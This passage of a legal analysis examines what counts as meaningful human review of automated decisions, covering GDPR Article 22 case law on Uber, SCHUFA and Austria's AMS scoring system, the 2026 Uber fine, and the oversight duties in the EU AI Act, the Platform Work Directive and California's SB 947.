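An employer cannot tell from any of the four definitions whether five minutes is long enough to review a rejected application. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens comes closest to making time part of the test. It says in its draft that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention, but that "there is no ideal time unit". That is reasonable, because a reviewer can spot a misplaced comma in seconds but may need a long conversation to understand a family's finances. Some social media moderators get a few seconds per post, and a researcher quoted in the draft concluded that it would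 be hard to call them decision makers.

The Dutch authority suggests testing the process with reviewers before it goes live and measuring how long they need, but it doesn't set a minimum review time. It also asks how many cases reviewers handle each day and whether they have to meet a minimum number. A deployer that ran such a test could compare the time reviewers needed with the time it later allows them. Nothing obliges it to run the test, or to change the workload if reviewers need more time than they are given.

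The EDPS is more specific about caseload. Its checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight duty, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. But it does not say how high the maximum may be, so a quota of 1,000 files in an eight-hour shift would satisfy that item while leaving about 29 seconds per file. The Dutch authority goes further on the legal consequences of haste in its letter to the tax authority.

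Neither regulator gives an expected override rate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the share of outputs that reviewers reject as a starting point for further investigation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version also includes monitoring of override rates. The EDPS would have organisations report override frequency to management, and warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in use. A high rate may therefore point to a bad system, and a low one to passive reviewers. If there were a fixed target, reviewers could meet it by overriding decisions at random.

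The ICO's criteria and California's definition do not include protection for staff who disagree with the system. The Dutch draft explains why this protection matters, using the example of the Polish employment offices described earlier. According to the staff handbook there, the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped to design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", and said they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm.

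The draft's advice is less clear than its diagnosis. It advises organisations not to punish a reviewer for making a mistake, then adds that incorrect decisions may still have consequences for the reviewer. Organisations need some way to deal with careless work, but a reviewer who is unsure about an override would want to know which mistakes could have consequences. Respondents to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation were also concerned that organisations may shift responsibility to individual reviewers for errors that come from wider choices about the system. One suggestion was to give reviewers a way to record their disagreement with the algorithm.

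The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight makes the broadest commitment, calling for operators to have the authority and ability to act independently "without fear of repercussions", according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025). The 2026 follow-up checklist is narrower. Its explicit protection against reprisal covers stopping the whole system but does not mention overriding a single decision.

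The checklist also recommends recording and analysing every override but suggests only sampling the general decision logs. A reviewer who disagrees with the system can therefore be certain that someone will examine the decision, while one who agrees may face perhaps a one in ten chance. This may be good quality control, but it resembles what discouraged the Polish staff. The Dutch authority acknowledges that monitoring can have a chilling effect and says that how an organisation carries it out and explains it can help. Examining agreements as often as overrides would remove the imbalance but require more auditing.

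None of the definitions directly specifies who has to prove that a review was meaningful. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the burden falls on the deployer when a regulator asks. The EU guidelines and the ICO's draft support this with their advice on records, while California's definition does not mention records.

The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, was using more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention, and reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them. This did not satisfy the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which wrote to the tax authority telling it to assess whether the intervention was meaningful and asking for a plan by 1 December 2025. The EU guidelines expect an organisation to describe its human involvement in a data protection impact assessment, but fewer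 than 10% of the tools belonged to a process with a completed one. In its reply, the Belastingdienst summarised the concern as a lack of meaningful intervention in some cases, or a failure so far to demonstrate it.

The Dutch authority has gone further than the EDPS on proof by asking a deployer to substantiate its reviews. But as a regulator, it had the power to demand information. A taxpayer or job applicant who suspects that nobody read their file may have little more than the result to start with, because the deployer holds the evidence of what the reviewer saw and how long they spent.

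## How courts and regulators have judged actual arrangements

Courts and regulators have applied Article 22 to several systems, including Uber's deactivation of drivers, a German credit score and an Austrian tool for sorting jobseekers. The official definitions gave them little help with the hardest questions, which were what a deployer has to prove about its reviewers and how heavily a person can rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

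### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Uber, the ride-hailing company, told a group of drivers that they had committed fraud and that it had deactivated their accounts. The drivers lost significant income and Uber had no personal contact with them, according to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber called the deactivations final. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that software had made the decisions without meaningful human intervention.

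Uber replied that a team of employees reviewed such cases. In 2021 the district court accepted this account, which put the deactivations outside Article 22. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in the EU agency's database on platform work.

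The courts seem to have differed over what counted as evidence of review. In 2021, it was enough that a team existed and was in a position to decide. The appeal court looked for signs that the team had actually decided these drivers' cases, and found little. The lack of personal contact matters particularly in a fraud case. A driver who took a long detour may have been cheating the passenger or avoiding a closed road, and a reviewer who never asks the driver has little to go on except the data that raised the suspicion.

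The finding mattered in practice because people subject to a solely automated decision can demand an explanation of it. The appeal court gave three judgments that day, one of them involving Ola, another ride-hailing company. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three, that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked. Uber had to disclose the factors behind a deactivation and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to challenge it. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information that a driver needed.

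Getting the information took longer. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. The drivers' union ADCU put the penalties at €584,000 in the title of its statement, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The union supported the claimants, but Eurofound's database also records the finding of non-compliance.

The appeal ruling shows what kind of review is inadequate, but not how much review would have been enough. A company could respond by phoning each driver before closing their account. The call would improve the review if the reviewer could act on the driver's answer, but would otherwise be another symbolic step.

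### A credit score as a decision

In the Amsterdam cases, everyone agreed that the deactivation was the decision, and the dispute was over whether a human had made it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, considered an earlier step in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call this judgment SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA uses personal data to calculate how likely a consumer is to repay a debt, and it sends the score to banks. On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA only prepares a decision and the bank makes it.

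The Court rejected the narrow reading after considering the three conditions in Article 22(1). The first is that there must be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a score. The second condition, that the decision rests solely on automated processing, was easily met because software produces the score. The third is a serious effect on the person. Here the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. A score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

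If the bank alone were treated as making a decision, a rejected applicant could not ask SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The applicant could ask the bank, but the bank generally would not know. The Court warned that this would leave "a lacuna in legal protection", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

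The judgment also confirmed the regulators' reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if no individual objects.

A human clerk at the bank does not necessarily help the credit agency. Suppose 100 applicants score below a bank's usual cut-off. The figures in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that the clerk relied on the score when refusing applicants.

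| What the clerk does | Refused | The bank's refusal | The agency's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks "refuse" without opening the file | 100 | Solely automated | An automated decision |
| Reads each file, but nearly always follows the score | 97 | Human, if the review is meaningful | Probably an automated decision |
| Reads each file and treats the score as one factor among several | 55 | Human | Probably not |

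SCHUFA changes the result in the middle row. The clerk may have the training, time and authority that the regulators' definitions require, so the refusal itself can fall outside Article 22. But the score came first and no human took part in producing it, so the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The contract exception covers a contract between the applicant and the organisation that makes the decision, and a loan applicant typically has no contract with the credit agency. That leaves explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. The CJEU noted the German court's serious doubts about the only German provision that might qualify, and left that court to decide whether it does.

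This means that the company supplying the score, at least, can no longer rely on a nominal reviewer at the end of a process that a machine controls. It also gives the applicant someone to ask for an explanation. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land, a news site on marketing and data protection.

### How strong is "strongly"?

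The CJEU did not say how much reliance counts as strong reliance. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took the description of the banks' behaviour from the referring court. Refusal "in almost all cases" is clearly enough, but the judgment leaves unclear whether refusal in 80% or 60% of cases would be, or whether a percentage is the right measure.

A percentage measures how often the clerk and the score agree, not how much the clerk relies on the score. If the score is reasonably accurate, a careful clerk who never saw it would also refuse many of the same people, because their payslips and debts would support the same decision. A bank with a lower refusal rate could still be relying on the score completely, for example if a fixed rule approves anyone with a guarantor and the score decides the rest. To tell agreement from reliance, the bank could have clerks decide a sample of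 files without seeing the score, much as DWP's reviewers do, and compare the results, though the judgment does not require this.

The test also makes the agency's legal position depend on what its customers do, so the same score can count as an automated decision at one bank but only as information at another. An agency that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to ask its customers to confirm that the score is only one factor among several. A bank can write that into its lending policy without changing what its clerks do. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness because it lets employers judge for themselves how much weight a tool carries.

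### The Austrian jobseeker system

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to require its advisers to use a scoring system called AMAS from 1 January 2021. The software used data such as age group, sex, education, health impairments, caring duties and career history to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. The group affected what help a person could get, and those with low prospects had access to 90–95% of the support measures but not to expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

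AMS advisers provided the human oversight. Guidelines told them to discuss the software's result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and make the final choice of group. Advisers could add information about motivation, debts, addiction and housing, which the software did not use.

The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. It accepted that the guidelines gave advisers the final say, but pointed out that they were internal instructions that did not bind the AMS and that no outsider could enforce. It also argued that short appointments would lead advisers to adopt the calculated value routinely. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It relied on the guidelines and training, and considered the lawfulness of the processing a separate matter from whether advisers would follow them in practice.

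Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's highest administrative court set aside the lower court's judgment. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) held that a score can be an automated decision even when an adviser has the final say. The training might show that advisers did not rely *exclusively* on the score, but it did not rule out that the score was decisive, which was the test after SCHUFA.

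The Verwaltungsgerichtshof extended SCHUFA to scores used within the organisation that produces them. The German case involved an agency, a bank and a consumer, and the CJEU's answer refers to a third party that receives the score. In the Austrian case, one organisation calculated the score and employed the people who used it. The Austrian court saw no reason to treat this differently, since separating the calculation from the final decision might be purely formal. On this reasoning, a bank that scores applicants with its own software would be in the same position as one that buys scores from an agency. A company that had relied on having a human at the end of an internal process would have to show that the human was not merely following the score.

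The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not decide whether AMAS passed. It sent the case back for a new hearing because the lower court had made no findings on which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them. The outcome mattered a great deal to the employment service (AMS), because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found nothing in the service's own statute that would authorise automated decisions of this kind.

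On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time with detailed findings about the advisers' role. PPC Land's account lists the main ones:

- A personal interview always came before the assessment.
- Advisers could see an explanation of how the software had classified someone, and could ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check a doubtful result.
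- They could correct the value, and the software could not later overwrite the correction.
- The AMS monitored how often advisers made changes, so that it could step in if someone routinely accepted the calculated value.
- Each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

The court concluded that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value where their own assessment differed. Unlike in the Polish employment offices, the monitoring was supposed to draw attention to advisers who never changed the value.

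The AMAS process is a much better design than a clerk with a "refuse" button, but the evidence for it consists mostly of instructions and controls. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a machine's recommendation. The court answered that, given the guidelines and the monitoring, there were "no indications that the consultants would nevertheless use AMAS as a decisive factor". The AMS won in Vienna because nothing showed that its advisers would defer to the score, whereas Uber had lost in Amsterdam because its reviews did not look like more than a formality. If the Viennese court had been as sceptical as the Amsterdam court, it might have asked for figures on how often advisers in the pilot changed the score and what happened to those who never did.

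This is partly because the courts had different material in front of them. The Uber drivers had already lost their accounts, so the appeal court could ask what the reviewers had done for each of them. AMAS had run only as a pilot and never became mandatory. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with it in autumn 2020, and so lost almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said the service would not revive the project. The ruling therefore approves a system whose controls will never be tested nationwide.

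The Austrian court's ruling on the AMS algorithm may not be final. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but that the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

### Proving that a score decided something

The Austrian courts have since made the SCHUFA test harder for individuals to use. In 2021 a man asked a credit agency what data it held about him, and later complained that it had not explained its scoring. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in the man's favour because it found that the score was a decisive factor in how the agency's clients treated people.

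In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling. It held that a court must identify a concrete decision about the person concerned, and establish that the score decisively influenced that decision and that the decision had a legal or similarly serious effect. It is not enough that a retailer could have used the score in this way. The judgment cites several earlier rulings to the same effect, so this is now settled law in Austria.

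The requirement makes sense because Article 22 is about decisions, and a score that nobody used has not led to one. But people often ask for an explanation to find out whether the score affected the outcome. The credit agency knows that a retailer requested the score, and the retailer knows what it did next, but the customer may have seen only that the option to pay by invoice was missing. The CJEU had widened the meaning of "decision" largely so that such customers could get an explanation from the agency. In Austria they now have to get evidence from the retailer first, or hope that the court obtains it.

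### The 2026 fine against Uber

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, describes the finding in *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch authority did not have to assess the quality of any human review.

The case covers deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. The systems also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations,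 according to the EDPB.

The investigation began when 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which filed a collective complaint with the French regulator in 2020. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 for other breaches. The organisation's backing probably mattered a great deal, because an individual driver would have struggled to keep a case going for six years.

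Uber disputes much of this. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to contest a suspension. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports a slightly different statement, that Uber *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. If both reports are accurate, Uber will need to explain on appeal what changed.

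Even as Uber describes them, the temporary suspensions are a problem, because drivers could contest them only after they had taken effect. The Dutch authority treated the suspension itself as a decision, because the driver could not earn through Uber while it lasted. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. Her view conflicts with letting software freeze an account and having a person look at it the next day, which many companies would consider reasonable. It is unclear from the published summaries whether a very short suspension, such as one lasting an hour, would also be serious enough to count.

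Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, and says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only that year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is roughly 1.85% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

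The fine is a strong warning to other deployers against having no human reviewer, but it gives them little guidance on how much review is enough. An employer whose manager spends five seconds on each rejected candidate could conclude, wrongly but in good faith, that the decision concerns a different kind of company. The 2023 appeal judgment is more relevant to that employer, although it involved far less money and no regulator's fine. If the courts uphold the 2026 decision because no person took part, they won't need to define meaningful review either. But if a court accepted Uber's claim that people did review permanent deactivations, it would have to judge the quality of that review.

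### Recruitment in 2027

European regulators could examine weaker forms of review in 2027, when they look at automated decisions in recruitment. The EDPB set up the framework for this joint enforcement action in October 2020, according to its *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*. National authorities volunteer to investigate the same subject in their own countries, and the EDPB publishes a report on the results.

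According to Privacy Track, the 2027 action will focus on tools that screen candidates, and on people's rights to access their data and not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Combining these rights makes sense, because a rejected candidate who cannot find out how the employer used a score has little chance of showing that the score decided the outcome. Some authorities may only gather facts, while others may open investigations or follow up existing ones, so an employer's risk will depend partly on where it recruits.

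The authorities have not yet chosen a method, which could be a questionnaire or an audit guide. The choice will affect what they find. The hiring manager in the ICO's study would be rated well in a questionnaire filled in by the personnel department, but an auditor with access to the system's logs could count how many of the red files the manager had opened.

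## Laws that give the overseer specified powers

Some newer statutes go further than Article 22 and regulate the human role. They specify what an overseer must be able to do or which qualifications a reviewer needs, and one forbids dismissing an overseer for doing the job. Unlike the regulators' definitions of meaningful involvement, these requirements bind deployers. But each law leaves gaps, and none sets a minimum time for a review.

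### What the AI Act's overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, which Annex III of the Act lists, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to:

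- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The power to disregard or reverse an output goes beyond what the GDPR requires. A vendor would be in breach if its hiring tool emailed rejections and gave recruiters no way to intervene, even if no candidate complained. But a tool that lets recruiters accept a recommendation with one click and requires a written justification for every override still offers an override. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a tool, but its case would rest mostly on that word.

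The provision on automation bias requires less than it seems to, because an overseer can know about the bias and still have it. A warning in the manual alone would have done little to help the experienced radiologists whose accuracy fell when the AI was wrong.

An overseer under Article 14 also has a different job from the human involved in decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Baum and Laux argue that lawyers often treat the two jobs as the same, although, in their terms, Article 22 is widely read as requiring a gate and Article 14 requires a switch. A bank could therefore comply with one law and not the other. If a well-trained employee watches a dashboard of loan refusals and can stop the system at any time, the bank may have good oversight under the AI Act, but each refusal the employee does not look at is still a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

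The bank might give both jobs to the same loan officer, who would approve individual cases and watch for signs that the whole system has gone wrong. Baum and Laux consider this double role a design problem that deployers need to address. An officer who has spent the week agreeing with the system's decisions is not well placed to notice a fault that has affected many of them.

### Two people for a face match

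Article 14 requires human approval in advance for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

How much a second checker helps depends largely on whether the two work "separately". If each checker wrongly confirms one in five false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will confirm only one in 25. If the second sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, the figure stays at one in five, and the deployer pays two salaries for the same error rate. Article 14 does not state whether the second checker may see the first one's answer, though "separately" suggests not. Even checkers who work independently will often make the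 same mistake, because they are looking at the same blurred picture.

The requirement for a second checker does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government can therefore remove the second checker for police and border forces, the most obvious users of this technology, even when a false match could lead to an arrest.

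### How the duties split between provider and deployer

The provider builds the means of oversight and the deployer supplies the people, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Deployer obligations*. Article 14 lets the provider build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

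The next paragraph of Article 26 limits this requirement by preserving "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when implementing the provider's oversight measures (quoted in activeMind.legal, *Article 26*). That freedom seems to cover staffing, workload and targets.

Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring tool that explains each score clearly and has a working override button. It assigns a trained loan officer, authorises the officer to depart from the score, and sends the officer 400 files a day. The vendor has met its obligations, and the lender can show competence, training and authority. A critic's best argument is that nobody can review 400 files a day properly, so the officer lacks the "necessary support". The law firm DLA Piper observes that this part of Article 26 draws attention to the deployer's operating environment as well as the provider's design.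 A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough time, but the lender would answer that workload concerns how it organises its own resources.

The provider could settle the argument in advance by setting a maximum of 40 files a day in its instructions for use. The lender would have to follow that limit, because a deployer can choose how to implement the provider's measures but not whether to implement them. Vendors have little commercial reason to set such a limit, since it makes their tool look expensive next to a rival without one.

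Before using a high-risk system, some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that describes how they will implement human oversight. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but Article 26 does not require them to log overrides.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the qualities an overseer needs, and national market surveillance authorities can enforce it. McClune (2026) is therefore too sweeping in the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, which complains that nobody says who exactly the overseer is or how to enforce the role. But neither article gives a number that an authority could compare with a deployer's practice if it wanted to challenge the deployer.

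### Article 6(3) and the return of the threshold

The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system used in a high-risk field listed in Annex III from these duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets one of four conditions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It may also look for patterns in past human decisions, as long as it is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.

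This resembles the "decision support" label from the recruitment study. A provider that can describe its product as preparation for a human decision does not have to design it for oversight, nor do its customers have to assign an overseer.

But the exemption is harder to abuse than Article 22's threshold. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* states that a system that profiles people can never use it, so the "fit" scores in the ICO's study would not qualify if an EU employer used them. Providers must also document why they consider a system exempt before they sell it, and must register it, according to activeMind.legal. EU inspectors can therefore start with a list of the providers that have claimed the exemption, whereas New York's hiring law requires neither documentation nor registration.

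The Commission has drafted guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. A passage quoted in *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification* requires the four conditions to "be interpreted narrowly", because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured text into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that copies details from CVs into a uniform table would probably qualify, but it would not if it also sorted the table by suitability.

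The provider has to make this judgment from the system's intended purpose, before anyone has used the system. A tool that summarises benefit claims may well be meant as preparation. If busy caseworkers read only the summaries, the tool influences most of their decisions, and the provider may never find out. The SCHUFA ruling created a similar difficulty by making a score's legal status depend on what the banks did with it.

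### When the duties apply, and what a standard could add

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The proposal to reword Article 22 is separate, and the EU is still negotiating it.

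The regulation's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the wording of Articles 14 or 26. However, it allows limits on Article 14 and other requirements for some AI in regulated products where product safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements.

The regulation also softened the "AI literacy" duty, which already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Until December 2027, an employer whose recruiters rely on a scoring tool has this duty under the AI Act, but not the stricter duty to assign a competent and well-supported overseer.

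The delay was partly meant to give Europe's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that explain how to comply. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For human oversight, the standard would need to define "effectively overseen" in terms that a provider can build to and an assessor can check.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an assessor might confirm that the system has an override button and that its manual mentions automation bias. In an experiment, the assessor could give overseers a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and count how many errors they catch. Checklists are cheap and treat every provider the same, but a system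 could pass one even if its overseers never caught an error.

An experiment would be far more informative about the system, but less informative about how it is used. If the provider's volunteers catch 80% of errors with ten minutes per file, that is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers would catch at a lender that allows one minute. The standards are mainly for providers, so even a demanding standard may add nothing to Article 26 on the deployer's staffing and workload.

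### Platform workers: an overseer the company cannot dismiss

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers the software that manages them. Article 10 deals with human oversight and Article 11 with human review.

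Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of their automated systems. As under the AI Act, the overseers need competence, training and authority, and their authority must extend to overriding automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job. At least every two years, it must also evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

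The protection from dismissal addresses the problem the Polish employment advisers faced, but an employer can usually find another reason to penalise an overseer. If a platform cuts an overseer's bonus for closing too few cases, the official reason is slowness, and the overseer would have to argue that careful overrides slowed the work.

The directive's requirement of sufficient staff is the closest any of these laws comes to regulating time. It gives an inspector grounds to compare the number of overseers with the number of decisions. But the directive sets no ratio, so a platform with three overseers for 50,000 drivers could still claim that three are sufficient.

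Article 10 also requires a person to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. The directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a platform cannot avoid this requirement by calling its software decision support. The requirement would settle the dispute over Uber's temporary suspensions of drivers, because software could no longer suspend an account and leave the review until the next day. It will sometimes be a serious burden, for example when a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning and the platform needs someone awake to act on it.

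But the directive does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision. A platform could employ someone to press "suspend" every few seconds, and a court would face the same question as in the Amsterdam case against Uber. The authority and protection that the directive guarantees overseers should make this harder to do. Article 11 also gives workers who object afterwards an explanation and a review.

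A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, which was due by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that only four of the 27 member states had met the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, listed them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive.

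Drivers and couriers in the other 23 countries generally cannot enforce Article 10 against a private company until their own parliament acts. The GDPR still applies, but its protection is weaker and less certain. The delay also gives national legislators time to define what a human decision requires, if they want to. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) warned them against creating "empty rights on paper".

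### California's SB 947: "solely" and "primarily"

California has taken a narrower approach with SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires human review only of decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee, not of decisions about hiring, pay or shifts, although businesses covered by the state's privacy regulations must also follow those regulations.

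The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), creates three levels of reliance on an automated system:

| How far the employer relies on the system | What the law requires |
| --- | --- |
| Solely | The employer may not do this |
| Primarily | A human must corroborate the decision, and the employee must get a written notice |
| Less than primarily | No corroboration or notice |

The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes the same omission in SB 7, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, and describes the lack of guidance on where one becomes the other as a possible compliance problem. The most natural reading is that corroboration separates the two, so an employer that acts on the output without it relies solely on the system. The boundary between "primarily" and anything less is harder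 to draw, and employers have an incentive to claim they fall below it, because an employer that describes the system as one factor among several owes the employee nothing under these provisions.

The law gives employers a reason to be careful with that claim. In a case about these duties, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Neither the four definitions of meaningful involvement nor New York's hiring law puts the burden of proof on the deployer so directly. An employer that keeps no record of how its managers reached their decisions will struggle to meet that burden.

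### What counts as corroboration

The reviewer may corroborate the output of the automated decision system (ADS) with personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. The reviewer may instead use the data "that was collected or used to produce the ADS output". The law joins these options with "or", so one of them is enough.

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations (SmarterArticles, 2026, *No Robo Bosses Act*). The system recorded "time off task", the minutes during which a worker's scanner was idle. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the process.

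If such a system recommends dismissing someone for 90 idle minutes in a shift, a reviewer might open the scanner log, find 90 idle minutes and confirm the output. On a literal reading, that is corroboration, but it only establishes that the software added up the minutes correctly. The log does not show whether a conveyor belt had broken down or the worker was helping an injured colleague, so the reviewer would have to ask someone.

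The legislature had considered a stricter test. According to a California Legislature analysis, the March 2026 version required employers to carry out "an independent investigation" whenever they used an automated output to assist with such a decision. The final law drops the investigation and applies only when the employer relies primarily on the output. Employers could fairly argue that a full investigation is excessive for a written warning about lateness, but the final law applies the same weaker test to dismissals.

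If a reviewer who looks further concludes that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee. In the warehouse, a reviewer who knew about the broken conveyor could call the 90-minute figure incomplete, and the employer would then need other grounds for a dismissal. The AI Act, by contrast, enables an overseer to reverse an output but does not expressly stop a manager from reinstating it.

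SB 947 does not expressly protect the reviewer who reaches that conclusion. It bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law, file complaints or help to enforce it. A reviewer whose manager objected to a refusal could argue that refusing helped to enforce the law, but the wording seems intended to protect the dismissed employee.

### Enforcing SB 947

The penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company but high relative to the cost of a review. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes, skipping the review saves $20, so the expected fine exceeds the saving if the chance of getting caught is above 4%. However, the benefit to an employer is much larger than $20 if it mainly wants to avoid reviews that would stop it from dismissing people.

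Enforcement depends on the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, because employees cannot sue under the law. An earlier version would have let them, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The same history shows that employees lost a right to a copy of 12 months of their own data and got a right to a description of it instead. The copy, with its times and dates, would be far more useful to a worker trying to prove that the scanner was idle during a breakdown.

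Late amendments also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed account deactivations from the main duties. The law therefore probably does not cover app drivers whom a company treats as independent contractors, the group the European directive was written to protect. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

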